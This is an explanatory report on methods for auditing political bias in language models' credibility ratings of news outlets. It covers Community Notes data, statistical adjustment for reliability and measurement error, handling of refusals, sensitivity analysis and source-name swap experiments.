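The higher number of notes proposed on Republican posts and the higher success rate of those notes therefore contribute about equally to the overall ratio of 2.3. After adjusting for topic and for account features such as follower count, Renault and colleagues found that a note's odds of success were still 63% higher on Republican posts. Two other ways of assigning party gave overall ratios of 1.7 and 2.1.

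The ratio also depends on the subject. Republicans wrote 81.9% of the flagged posts about health (4.5 for every Democratic one) but 63.7% of those about the economy (1.8 for every Democratic one). A model that checked mostly health claims could show a much larger raw gap than one that checked economic claims, even if both models applied the same standard.

A larger number of Republican posts doesn't seem to be the cause. In a random sample of 474,394 English posts from 2014 to 2024, Democrats wrote more than Republicans, although the Republican share rose after Elon Musk bought the company. Renault and colleagues also argue that if Democrats dominated Community Notes, the requirement for agreement across viewpoints should make the imbalance smaller among successful notes than among proposed ones, but it was larger.

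### Selection, raters and shared blind spots

The harder problem is that users choose which posts to check. Suppose each party writes 1,000 misleading posts, and users write sound notes on 200 Republican posts and 100 Democratic posts. Republicans would have twice as many flagged posts, and no rule for rating notes could correct this, because nobody wrote notes on the other misleading posts. Something similar may happen on X. *Request a Note* (2025) found that, among posts for which users had requested a note, Republican posts were more likely to get one, and acknowledges that partisan selection may be part of the reason.

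The higher success rate of notes on Republican posts is good evidence that users weren't combing those posts for trivial faults, since we would then expect more of the notes to fail. But success also depends on the raters, because a note needs some support from raters on the same side as the post's author. If right-leaning raters accepted 60% of sound notes against their own side and left-leaning raters accepted only 40%, notes on Republican posts could succeed 1.5 times as often even if notes on both sides' posts were equally accurate.

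There is little evidence that Republicans are so willing to concede. In a survey by Wojcik and colleagues, nearly 80% of Democrats but only about half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful. But the survey covered ordinary Twitter users in 2022, and the people who rate notes may be different.

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, studied those raters using the same sample of notes. On a scale from −1 (Democratic) to +1 (Republican), the raters' average leaning was −0.08, but the most active tenth leaned Republican. This makes a simple explanation based on Democratic raters less plausible.

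However, the scale infers a rater's politics from the ratings, so supporting a correction to a Republican post counts as anti-Republican whether or not the correction is right. An impartial rater might see 60 notes on Republican posts, 36 of them sound, and 40 on Democratic posts, 16 of them sound. Judging every note correctly would give this rater a score of −0.20, further towards the Democrats than the real average. The scale therefore can't separate bias from accuracy if one party's posts are misleading more often.

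Nudo and colleagues also found that a few raters have surprising influence. When they reran X's algorithm without the 10 most active raters, 4,587 of 152,565 published notes (3%) lost their published status. That is far too few to eliminate a ratio of 2.3, but it makes the verdict on any single post less certain.

In simulations for *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the rule worked very well when everyone rated every note, but with more realistic data it consistently failed to publish over 40% of helpful notes. An evaluator therefore shouldn't treat a post as accurate just because it has no note.

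Reliability measures may need to balance more than left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and gave each person two viewpoint dimensions instead of one. The second dimension reduced prediction error on unseen ratings by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. They interpret the second dimension as trust in institutions, partly because notes on COVID and Ukraine lie furthest along it.

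Among heavily rated notes that hardly divided left from right, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second dimension, but only 11.7% of those that divided raters most on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been worse. But a panel split evenly between Democrats and Republicans could still consist mostly of people who trust public health agencies, or mostly of people who don't. Evaluators recruiting a panel to judge health or foreign news should ask candidates about their trust in institutions as well as their party.

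Community Notes also relies partly on experts, since its writers often cite professional fact-checkers. Recent notes rely partly on language models too. R Street reports that AI wrote 13.9% of the notes displayed in its study. Older notes are therefore a safer benchmark for a model, provided the model hasn't learned them in training.

For the same reason, another chatbot's judgment is a poor substitute for a panel's. *@Grok Is This True?* found that both Grok and Perplexity rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate more often. This agrees with the human evidence, but both models may have learned from the same fact-checks.

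### Repeating the analysis with rival ratings

Every reliability measure could plausibly be biased, so an evaluator should run the same comparison with expert ratings, a balanced panel and a single-party panel. The single-party panel should come from the party with more reason to dispute the conclusion. An evaluator should therefore use Republican raters to show that a model does not penalise right-leaning outlets, or Democratic raters to show that it does.

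Suppose Democrats underrate right-leaning outlets by 10 points and Republicans overrate them by 10. Experts underrate them by 4, and the balanced panel gets them right. Left-leaning outlets get accurate ratings from everyone. Three models follow true reliability, except that two of them also take points off right-leaning outlets. An evaluator who compares outlets with equal ratings would find these gaps, where a positive number means that the model treats the right worse:

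| Ratings used | No penalty | 5-point penalty | 15-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats only | −10 | −5 | 5 |
| Experts | −4 | 1 | 11 |
| Balanced panel | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Republicans only | 10 | 15 | 25 |

If a gap against the right remains with the Democratic ratings, that is strong evidence of a penalty, because those ratings make the model look more favorable to the right than it is. If the gap disappears with the Republican ratings, that is strong evidence against a penalty. A gap that appears only with the Republican ratings is weak evidence of a penalty, because the model with no penalty also has one.

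For the model with the 5-point penalty, the answer depends on which raters are used. The evaluator should report the whole range of results and say which ratings each conclusion requires, without picking the balanced panel as a compromise. The evaluator should then find the outlets on which the raters differ most, such as Fox News, and have people check a sample of articles from those outlets without seeing the outlets' names.

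Mosleh and Rand (2022), in *Measuring exposure to misinformation from political elites on Twitter*, found that more conservative users shared lower-quality news according to both fact-checkers and a politically balanced panel. The standardised coefficient was −0.55 with the fact-checkers' ratings and −0.39 with the panel's. An evaluator with a result like this could be fairly confident about the direction but not the size, because the fact-checkers may have been too hard on conservative sites, or the panel's ratings may have been noisier, which would also weaken the relationship.

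These comparisons need to use the same outlets throughout. Expert ratings cover thousands of sites and the balanced panel in these studies covered 60, so a change in the gap could otherwise come from the sites instead of the raters. The ratings also need a common scale and similar dates. The reasoning about single-party panels assumes that each party favours its own outlets, which the evaluator should check in the ratings. In countries with more than two main parties, the evaluator has to decide before seeing the results how much weight each party gets.

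## Adjusting observed ratings for reliability

Once an evaluator has a leaning score and a credibility rating for each outlet, they can calculate an adjusted gap, which is the difference between left and right that remains after accounting for reliability. There are several ways to calculate it, and on the same data, a model that ignores politics can appear to favour the right by one method and the left by another.

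### Subtraction, regression and matching

In the formulas below, M is the model's rating of an outlet and E is the expert rating, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A subscript on M or E indicates the average for one side. A positive gap means the model favours the left.

Subtraction takes the expert rating away from the model's rating and compares the results for the two sides:

gap = (M_left − E_left) − (M_right − E_right)

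Regression fits a line to all the outlets at once:

M = a + b × E + c × L

L is 1 for a left-leaning outlet and 0 for a right-leaning one. The slope b is how much the model's rating rises with the expert rating among outlets on the same side, and c is the adjusted gap. Fitting the line by least squares gives

c = (M_left − M_right) − b × (E_left − E_right).

The subtraction formula is equivalent to this expression with b set to 1, so it assumes that the model's ratings rise one for one with the experts'. A model whose ratings are less spread out than the experts' violates that assumption, regardless of any partisan bias.

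The matching method pairs each right-leaning outlet with a left-leaning one that has nearly the same expert rating, then averages M_left − M_right over the pairs. It doesn't assume a linear relationship between M and the expert rating, but it excludes outlets without a match. A cruder version sorts outlets into a few reliability groups and compares left-leaning with right-leaning outlets within each group.

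### Nine models and 7,523 sites

Yang and Menczer adjusted for reliability by subtraction. They started from the combined expert ratings that Lin and colleagues published and kept the 7,523 sites that also appeared in a popularity ranking from September 2022, which removed dead sites. They tested nine models available in 2024: four from OpenAI, three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 and two of Google's Gemini 1.5. They gave each model only a site's domain name and asked for a credibility rating from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, or −1 if the model had no information about the site.

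The models agreed with each other much more than with the experts. Across the 3,077 sites that all nine rated, the average rank correlation (which compares only the order of the sites) was 0.79 between pairs of models and 0.50 between models and experts. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models summarise descriptions of outlets from their training data, much of which they probably share. If so, agreement among nine models is hardly stronger evidence about an outlet than one model's rating.

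For the political test, Yang and Menczer used the 2,683 sites that also had audience-based leaning scores. To account for the higher expert ratings of left-leaning sites, they defined a site's bias score as the model's rating minus the expert rating, then compared the average scores of left- and right-leaning sites.

Without political instructions, seven of the nine models favoured the left by a statistically significant amount. GPT-4 and o1-mini did not. The paper's abstract reports a liberal bias in all nine, which goes further than its results.

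That doesn't show that GPT-4 and o1-mini are unbiased, though. The paper reports t-statistics, which divide the gap by its standard error and so depend on the number of sites as well as the size of the gap. Suppose bias scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the sites are split evenly between the two sides. A gap of 0.03 gives a t-statistic of 3.9 with 2,683 sites but only 1.8 with 600, which falls short of the usual threshold of about 2. Larger models declined to rate sites more often, so GPT-4 may simply have had fewer ratings to compare. With all 2,683 sites, a gap of just 0.015 could reach significance. A t-statistic is therefore a poor guide to how much a bias matters, and evaluators should report the gap itself with a margin of error.

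Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent. The Republican role produced a conservative bias in all nine models, and the Democratic role produced a liberal bias in all except o1-mini. In the Independent role, five models showed no significant bias, and four showed a liberal bias that was weaker than in the Democratic role.

These results are in one respect the most secure in the study. When an evaluator compares two roles for the same outlets, the expert ratings cancel out:

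(M_Republican − E) − (M_Democrat − E) = M_Republican − M_Democrat

Errors in the expert ratings therefore can't explain why the roles differ. But the comparison shows only that a short instruction can move the ratings, not whether the default ratings are biased, because judging bias requires a standard for what the ratings should be.

Models' ratings in the Independent role were also closer to the experts' than their default ratings were. Averaging a model's Democratic and Republican ratings usually matched the experts better than either role alone, much as averaging both parties' ratings did with human panels. Developers might reasonably try either approach, but matching the experts more closely makes ratings fairer only if the experts are fair.

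### Why the methods can contradict each other

The psychologist Frederic Lord described the underlying problem in 1967. In his invented example, a university weighs its students in September and again in June. Boys are heavier than girls on average, and neither group's average changes. One statistician subtracts each student's first weight from the second and concludes that sex made no difference to weight gain. Another uses regression to compare boys and girls who started at the same weight and finds that the boys gained more.

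Some statisticians think Lord's two analysts answered different questions. Tennant, Tomova and colleagues (2023), in *Lord's 'paradox' explained*, argue that both methods can aim at the same effect but tend to err in opposite directions. They simulated students for whom being male added 6.0 kg to the second weight at any given starting weight. Subtracting the first weight from the second gave an effect of 0.0 kg. Regression gave the correct 6.0 kg when the weights were measured perfectly, but 7.8 kg when they contained random error.

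The same thing can happen with news outlets, with political side in place of sex, the expert rating in place of the first weight and the model's rating in place of the second. Suppose that true reliability averages 0.7 on the left and 0.5 on the right. A model ignores politics and gives every outlet

M = 0.30 + 0.5 × true reliability.

Its average rating is 0.65 for the left and 0.55 for the right, a raw gap of 0.10. If the expert ratings are free of error, subtraction gives

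(0.65 − 0.70) − (0.55 − 0.50) = −0.10,

which looks like a tilt of 0.10 to the right. The model bunches its ratings towards the middle. It gives too little credit to outlets above 0.6 and too much to outlets below it, and more of the good outlets are on the left.

Regression on the same error-free ratings finds the correct slope of 0.5, and the gap disappears:

0.10 − 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.

Real ratings contain errors, however. Suppose each expert rating is the outlet's true reliability plus random error, with the same amount of error on both sides. Among outlets on the same side, 60% of the variance in ratings reflects real differences and 40% is noise. The errors average out, so each side's mean rating is still correct, but noise weakens the link between the experts' ratings and the model's. The slope falls to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and regression gives

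0.10 − 0.3 × (0.70 − 0.50) = 0.04.

The politically blind model now appears to favour the left.

To see why, take one outlet from each side with an expert rating of 0.60. That is low for a left-leaning outlet, and some of the shortfall is probably bad luck, so the best estimate of its true reliability is 0.7 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.64. For a right-leaning outlet, 0.60 is high and probably includes some good luck, so the best estimate is 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.56. The model responds to true reliability and gives the two outlets 0.62 and 0.58 on average. The outlets have equal expert ratings but aren't equally reliable, and the difference of 0.04 between the model's ratings is accurate. Matching has the same problem because it compares outlets with equal expert ratings.

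| Method | Error-free expert ratings | Noisy expert ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.10 to the right | 0.10 to the right |
| Regression | No gap | 0.04 to the left |
| Matching | No gap | 0.04 to the left |

*mecor* (Nab, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) gives the general formula, in which error in one variable shifts the coefficient of another by the product of two quantities. Here, those are the effect of true reliability on the model's rating (0.5) and the difference in true reliability between left- and right-leaning outlets with the same expert rating (0.08), so the shift is again 0.04.

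Adding more outlets doesn't help. With 40 outlets, a false gap of 0.04 would usually fall within the margin of error, but with thousands it would be highly significant. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise in hot weather. They simulated 120 days and adjusted for people's impressions of the heat instead of the recorded temperature. Ice cream sales still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of the simulations, and they show that such false findings become more common as the sample grows.

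Regression is closer than subtraction to the strict definition of partisan bias, because it tests whether the model treats outlets with equal expert ratings differently, while subtraction tests whether the model's disagreements with the experts favour one side. *Analyses of 'change scores' do not estimate causal effects in observational data* (2019) points out that adding the starting value to an analysis of differences makes it equivalent to the regression. Adding the expert rating as a variable would therefore be enough to convert an analysis of Yang and Menczer's bias scores into the regression.

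### Whether subtraction could have produced the liberal result

In the worked example, subtraction made a neutral model look conservative. Yang and Menczer found a liberal tilt, so bunched ratings alone can't explain their result. If their models did bunch their ratings together, the true liberal tilt is larger than subtraction suggests.

Liberal bias among the experts would not explain the result either. If the experts underrated right-leaning sites, subtracting their ratings would make the models' ratings look more favorable to the right than they are. This objection and the previous one, if correct, would therefore strengthen the study's main finding.

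A model that ignored politics could still look liberal under subtraction if its ratings rose by more than one point for each point of true reliability, because it would exaggerate the left's advantage. By a rough calculation that treats the 0.50 as an ordinary correlation and the expert ratings as perfect, the model's ratings would have to be more than twice as spread out as the experts'. If only 60% of the variance in expert ratings is real, 1.2 times the experts' spread (0.6 / 0.50) would be enough, which is not implausible for some of the models. Yang and Menczer have published their data, so someone could settle the point by running the regression and correcting it for noise.

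### Audits since then

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, compared outlets of different political orientations within each reliability group. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each outlet was reliable. NewsGuard classed 1,188 of the outlets as reliable and 1,098 as unreliable. To keep the most common kinds of outlet from dominating, Loru and colleagues drew 40 outlets from each combination of political orientation and reliability, and repeated the draw 10,000 times.

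Among the outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly called right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. This fits Yang and Menczer's result and doesn't depend on subtraction. But "reliable" covers a wide range of NewsGuard scores, so the right-leaning outlets in this group may still differ in reliability from the others.

Suppose a model calls 30% of outlets with a score of 65 unreliable, and 5% of outlets with a score of 95, regardless of their politics. If a fifth of the reliable left-leaning outlets score 65 and the rest score 95, the model will misclassify 10% of them. If three-fifths of the reliable right-leaning outlets score 65 and the rest score 95, it will misclassify 20%. Matching on the full score would remove this false 10-percentage-point gap.

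Loru and colleagues say their result does not show partisan preferences. They think the models probably learned to associate right-wing language with misinformation and then applied the association too widely. That is plausible, but it would be statistical discrimination, which still counts as partisan bias if the outlets really were equally reliable.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared models' ratings with those of political camps as well as experts. They asked three open models to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets. For the American outlets, they used Media Bias/Fact Check as the expert standard and a YouGov survey as the measure of public trust. The table gives the rank correlations for credibility.

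| | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Experts | – | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

All three models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans, but so were the experts. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest that the models' apparent left-wing tilt may reflect agreement with experts rather than a political stance.

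Their figures can be used to check for a pull towards Democrats beyond what the experts' ratings explain. If a model's ratings were simply the experts' ratings plus random noise, its correlation with Democrats would equal its correlation with the experts multiplied by the experts' correlation with Democrats. For Llama, that would be 0.81 × 0.72, or 0.58, but the actual figure is 0.36. The other two models also fall short of their predicted values, so there is no sign of an extra pull. The check is crude, because it rests on 27 outlets and the models used a different rating scale for each comparison. It also doesn't test whether the experts are biased.

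The models may also have learned the experts' ratings. GPT-OSS named Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally. A high correlation with Media Bias/Fact Check could then partly reflect memory of its ratings.

The German results don't show the same pattern. Llama's credibility ratings correlated at 0.57 with those of the "liberal right" group and at 0.45 with those of the "liberal left", but neither correlation was statistically significant. Media Bias/Fact Check designed its political scale mainly for the United States, so the scale is a doubtful standard for German politics.

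*Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh* (Prama and Islam, 2025) tested nine models on the country's 20 most popular outlets. The average correlations were 0.72 among models and 0.45 with journalism experts, close to Yang and Menczer's figures. Six of the nine models favoured outlets aligned with the left-leaning Awami League. With only 20 outlets, a few unusual ones could strongly affect that result.

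All these audits used models released between 2023 and 2025. Their methods carry over to late-2026 models, but the gaps may differ in size.

### Correcting for noise in the ratings

An evaluator who knows what share of the variance in expert ratings is real can correct the slope by dividing it by that share. In the worked example, 0.3 / 0.6 restores the true slope of 0.5, and the false gap of 0.04 disappears. This is a simple form of *regression calibration*. Nab and colleagues offer free software for it in the statistical language R, including methods for calculating the margin of error.

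Estimating the share requires extra data, such as ratings from two organisations. If their errors are independent and equally large, the correlation between their ratings among outlets on the same side estimates the share directly. If the organisations make the same mistakes, the correlation will be too high and the correction too small.

The calculation has to use outlets on the same side. A correlation across all outlets also reflects the average difference between left and right, so it overstates how well the ratings separate outlets within each side. If true reliability has a standard deviation of 0.15 within each side, the share in the example would appear to be 68% instead of 60%, and a false gap of about 0.01 would remain.

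A better but more expensive option is to thoroughly check a random sample of outlets from each side, for instance with fact-checks that hide the outlet's name. Nab and colleagues call this an internal validation study. It can reveal bias as well as noise, because the evaluator can see whether one side's ratings are too low.

Without either kind of data, the evaluator can still try a range of assumptions. Nab and Groenwold (2021), in *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation*, recommend regression calibration for this. They compared it with a method that adds more and more noise to the data, tracks how the estimate changes, and extrapolates back to zero noise. In their simulations of linear and logistic regression, the median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19.0% for the alternative. For the worked example, the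 results look like this:

| Assumed share of real variance | Corrected slope | Adjusted gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.04 to the left |
| 80% | 0.375 | 0.025 to the left |
| 60% | 0.50 | None |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.02 to the right |

An evaluator who can't rule out 60% shouldn't report a left-wing tilt from these data.

Averaging several ratings of each outlet also helps. Averaging two equally noisy, independent ratings raises the real share of the variance from 60% to 75% and reduces the false gap in an uncorrected regression from 0.04 to 0.025. Similarly, in a simulation by Tennant and colleagues, using two starting weights reduced the estimate from 7.8 kg to 7.0 kg, still above the true 6.0 kg.

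Adjusting for reliability does not remove a slant that the raters share, so evaluators still need to repeat the corrected analysis with ratings from politically balanced panels and from single-party panels.

### When the two sides barely overlap

An adjusted gap is most trustworthy where both sides have outlets with similar ratings. Suppose a dataset contains only four outlets. The model gives a rating of 0.8 to any outlet with an expert rating of at least 0.6. For any other outlet, it subtracts from 0.8 the amount by which the expert rating falls below 0.6.

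| Outlet | Expert rating | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Left A | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Left B | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Right A | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Right B | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The model ignores politics, but nobody could tell that from these outlets. The raw gap is 0.20, and the average expert ratings are 0.40 apart. Adjusting with the slope among left-leaning outlets, which is 0, would leave a gap of 0.20 to the left, while using the slope among right-leaning outlets, which is 1, would give a gap of 0.20 to the right. A single shared slope of 0.5 gives the correct gap of zero, but only because the outlets happen to be equally spread out on both sides.

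Tennant and colleagues advise restricting the analysis to the range where the groups overlap. For example, an evaluator might compare only outlets with expert ratings between 0.5 and 0.7, if both sides have many outlets in that range. The conclusion would then apply only to outlets of middling reliability, not to the best or worst on either side.

Overlap can be small even in a large dataset. Loru and colleagues had 2,286 outlets in total but drew 40 per group because their smallest group had only 40. Before calculating anything, an evaluator should plot the ratings for each side and count the outlets in each part of the range.

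The evaluator still has to correct for noise after restricting the comparison to the overlapping range. Left-leaning outlets in that range are likely to be more reliable than they are rated, and right-leaning outlets less reliable, as with the two outlets at 0.60.

### What else to hold equal

Equally reliable outlets can still differ in fame and age, which also affect models' choices. Khan and colleagues tested such cues directly by asking models to rank two news sources given only their follower counts or only their founding years. In observational data, an evaluator can add follower count and founding year to the regression to compare outlets of equal reliability, fame and age.

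Some variables shouldn't go into the regression because they closely track an outlet's politics. Suppose a model lowers its rating by 0.10 for any outlet that Wikipedia describes as "partisan", whatever the outlet's accuracy, and that among equally reliable outlets, half of those on the right and a tenth of those on the left are described that way. The model then rates outlets on the right 0.04 lower on average. Adjusting for the description would reduce this gap to zero and hide the difference in treatment that the evaluator is looking for.

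Models do sometimes seem to react to politics in this way. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives an example in which Llama 3.3 rated the Bluegrass Institute's website low in credibility because it seemed to be a think tank "with a clear ideological bias", while Media Bias/Fact Check rated it high. The model's stated reason was about ideology rather than errors, but one example can't establish a pattern or show that the model would have rated a think tank on the other side higher.

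A useful rule is to adjust for things a model could respond to without information about an outlet's politics, such as the outlet's age, but not for descriptions of its politics. Newsroom size is a harder case, because an outlet's politics may affect its income and therefore its staffing. Size can then affect both the outlet's accuracy and how much information the model has about it.

Leaving out a factor like this can distort the result. In another version of their simulation, Tennant and colleagues let sex affect physical activity, which affected both weights. Regression then gave 2.4 kg instead of the true 6.0 kg, even though the weights were measured perfectly. They recovered the right answer with *g-computation*, which models the extra factor separately and then predicts the outcome for each group at the same starting weight. An evaluator who wants to include the effect of politics on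 newsroom size needs a method like this, but adding newsroom size to the regression is enough to test only whether the model responds to politics itself.

### Outlets that models decline to rate

Every adjusted gap leaves out the outlets that the model didn't rate. In Yang and Menczer's audit, only 40.9% of the sites received ratings from all nine models, and refusals were more common for less popular sites. A comparison limited to the sites that all nine rated mostly covers well-known outlets, so it can't show how the models treat small ones.

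Models that answer more often aren't necessarily better informed. Yang and Menczer checked 200 sites by hand and found that smaller models in the same family tended to make more outright errors. One site, aldf.com, belongs to the American Lyme Disease Foundation. Five models mistook it for the Animal Legal Defense Fund, and o1-mini attributed it to an "American Lebanese Democratic Federation". A rating based on such a mistake isn't evidence of how the model treats the real outlet, and it could add to the gap if the mistaken identity has a political leaning.

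Refusals can also hide a gap. Suppose a model rates 80 of 100 left-leaning outlets and 60 of 100 equally reliable right-leaning ones, and the ratings average 0.65 on both sides, so the rated outlets show no gap. But if the missing ratings could average anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70 on each side, the average across all 100 outlets would be between 0.60 and 0.66 for the left and between 0.55 and 0.67 for the right. The full gap could be anything from 0.07 in favour of the right to 0.11 in favour of the left.

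Evaluators should report refusal rates for each political side, comparing outlets of similar popularity and reliability. If a search system skips outlets that its model doesn't recognise, a difference in refusals could matter more than a difference in ratings. Evaluators should also exclude the refusal code, −1, from the averages, since counting it as a rating would make obscure outlets look very unreliable.

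### How strong a missing factor would have to be

No dataset records everything that might affect a model's judgement, so *sensitivity analysis* calculates how large an unmeasured difference would have to be to explain the whole gap in ratings.

The simplest version follows from what *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022) calls Cochran's formula. For a factor that an outlet either has or lacks, the false gap is

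effect of the factor on the model's rating × difference between the sides in how common it is,

with both quantities calculated among outlets that are equal on everything already in the regression. *Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Decomposition Analysis* (2022) notes that yes-or-no factors are the easiest to interpret, because the result doesn't depend on the units of measurement.

Suppose the adjusted gap is 0.04 in favour of the left, and being a household name adds 0.10 to the rating a model gives an outlet. Fame could explain the whole gap only if household names were 40 percentage points more common among left-leaning outlets than among equally reliable right-leaning ones. If the difference is 10 points, fame explains 0.01 of the gap and leaves 0.03 unexplained.

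When the evaluator has no particular factor in mind, the *robustness value* gives a more general answer. As *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) defines it, this is how strongly a missing factor would have to be associated with both the cause and the outcome to reduce the estimate by a chosen amount, assuming the two associations are equally strong. Here the cause is political side and the outcome is the model's rating. To remove the whole gap in an ordinary regression, the value is

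RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²), where f = |t| / √(degrees of freedom).

For an adjusted gap with a t-statistic of 5 across 2,683 outlets, f is about 0.097 and the robustness value is 9.2%. A missing factor that explained 9.2% of the remaining variation in both political side and the model's ratings would remove the gap entirely. A moderately strong missing factor could therefore account for a gap whose t-statistic would normally count as overwhelming evidence. If, in the worst case, the factor explained all the remaining variation in the model's ratings, it would need to explain only 0.9% of the variation in political side.

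Whether 9.2% is a lot depends on the subject. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes how to judge this by comparing the missing factor with ones already in the data. If founding year explains 2% of the remaining variation in both political side and the model's ratings, a missing factor would have to be more than four times as strong as founding year on both counts to remove the gap. If follower count explains 10% of each, another factor of similar strength would be enough, and the evaluator should look for one before calling the gap partisan bias.

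## Hiding and swapping source names

Even if an evaluator adjusts observational data carefully, an unrecorded factor may explain the gap. An experiment that changes only the outlet's name on an article can rule out many such factors at once. If a model rates the article higher under one name than under another, the article's topic, style and accuracy can't be the reason.

### How to run the test

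The evaluator collects articles from both political sides and keeps their text fixed. The model first judges them with every source label hidden, including web addresses and mentions of the outlet in the text, and then with the true labels restored. In a *label swap*, the evaluator puts the names of right-leaning outlets on articles from left-leaning ones, and vice versa.

Suppose a model repeatedly chooses between a left-leaning and a right-leaning article about the same event, with these results:

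| Labels | How often the model picks the left-leaning article |
|---|---|
| Hidden | 55% |
| True | 75% |
| Swapped | 35% |

Swapping the names moves the result by 40 points, or 20 points either side of 55%. The text accounts for only 5 points, the amount by which 55% exceeds an even split. Hiding the labels also gives 55%, the midpoint of the other two results. If it gave a figure far from that midpoint, the effect of a name would probably depend on the article it was attached to.

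The order of the articles matters too. A model that picks the first article 70% of the time, whatever it contains, will seem to favour whichever side the evaluator puts first. Showing every pair in both orders cancels this out.

Each judgement also needs a separate conversation, so that earlier scores can't influence later ones, as they may have done in Loi's exploratory audit. In early versions of the paper, Loi wrote that the conversation was reset between ratings, but in the October 2026 revision he reported that in 24 of the 26 runs every rating came from one continuing conversation. Loi therefore withdrew the tables of effect sizes and the claim of a three-to-one asymmetry between political sides.

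The label should take the form the model would see in real use. In tests by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check in 80% of comparisons when it saw the name, but in only 53% when it saw the account handle, @apfactcheck. An evaluator who used handles would have missed most of that preference.

Finally, the evaluator has to decide whether to ask the model for ratings or choices. Choices can magnify a small preference, since a model that rates a text 0.71 under one name and 0.70 under another might choose the first every time. Ratings measure how much the name changes the model's assessment, while choices measure how often it changes what a reader gets.

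### Three articles about the same event

Khan and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind on political news, using twelve models from six developers. Most of the models were small, and the best known were GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

Khan and colleagues began with 25 pairs of short news stories written by a ChatGPT model. Both stories in a pair covered the same topic, such as a concert that ended early because of rain. The researchers attached the names of 60 outlets, 20 each from the left, centre and right, and asked the models which story better met journalistic standards. They also asked the models to rank pairs of outlets directly, without any stories.

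For each outlet, they calculated the percentage of comparisons it won. If names made no difference, every outlet would win about half of its comparisons, and the standard deviation of these percentages would be close to zero. If a model always chose the higher outlet in a strict ranking, the percentages would run evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation between 29 and 30.

| Model | Asked about outlets directly | Choosing between stories |
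|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.7 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek's version of Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3 | 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 |

When asked directly, the first three models came close to a strict ranking. Their preferences weakened when they read stories, but remained strong even for stories with little political content. The two versions of Llama 3.1 8B share a base model but differ in their later training, so the later training must have affected how much names matter.

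The second experiment used real articles from AllSides. Khan and colleagues describe the dataset as 3,855 events, each with one article from the left, one from the centre and one from the right. Their appendix instead refers to 3,855 complete articles out of 5,000 collected, so the exact size is unclear. They prompted each model to act as an experienced news editor, choose the article it would prefer to publish and explain why. They varied the order of the articles so that no side benefited from its position.

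Each model made these choices under six conditions. The first hid the sources, and the second showed them. The third showed the sources with an instruction not to be swayed by preconceived notions about them. In the other three, Khan and colleagues swapped source names between two of the political groups, for example giving left-leaning articles the names of right-leaning outlets.

Right-leaning articles were at a disadvantage even with the sources hidden, and showing the names increased that disadvantage for most of the larger models. Swapping the names also changed the choices noticeably. Right-leaning articles were chosen more often when they carried the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets, and most of the names that helped were ones the models had preferred in the first experiment. The smaller models chose more evenly among left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, as expected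 from their weaker preferences for outlets.

The instruction to ignore preconceptions barely helped, and sometimes it increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles. This suggests that developers may not be able to fix the problem with a line in the system prompt. However, the same instruction also told models to look for a well-rounded view and supporting evidence, so any change could have come from that new definition of quality rather than from models ignoring the source's name.

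The wording of the basic prompt may also have affected the results. It told models that a good article should be "well-written, informative, and unbiased", which gave them a reason to avoid any outlet with a partisan reputation. A prompt that asked for the most informative article might produce a smaller effect.

Khan and colleagues also searched ten large collections of training text for an explanation of the rankings, counting the documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards". Fox News appeared in many of these documents but the models ranked it low, while CNN and the BBC appeared in fewer and ranked high. The number of mentions therefore can't explain the rankings, but the count didn't distinguish praise from criticism.

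### How the political conclusion changes

In the invented example, the model chooses mostly by source name. It picks the left-leaning article 75% of the time with the true labels, and the right-leaning article 65% of the time with the labels swapped. Someone who saw only one of these results could wrongly conclude that the model prefers left-wing content, or right-wing content if they saw only the second.

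Khan and colleagues argue that earlier findings of a left-leaning skew in models' news recommendations partly reflect this kind of preference for outlets. If a model is reacting to an outlet's name, a right-leaning outlet would gain little by adopting more neutral wording, and a developer who trained the model to treat liberal and conservative arguments evenly might not remove the skew.

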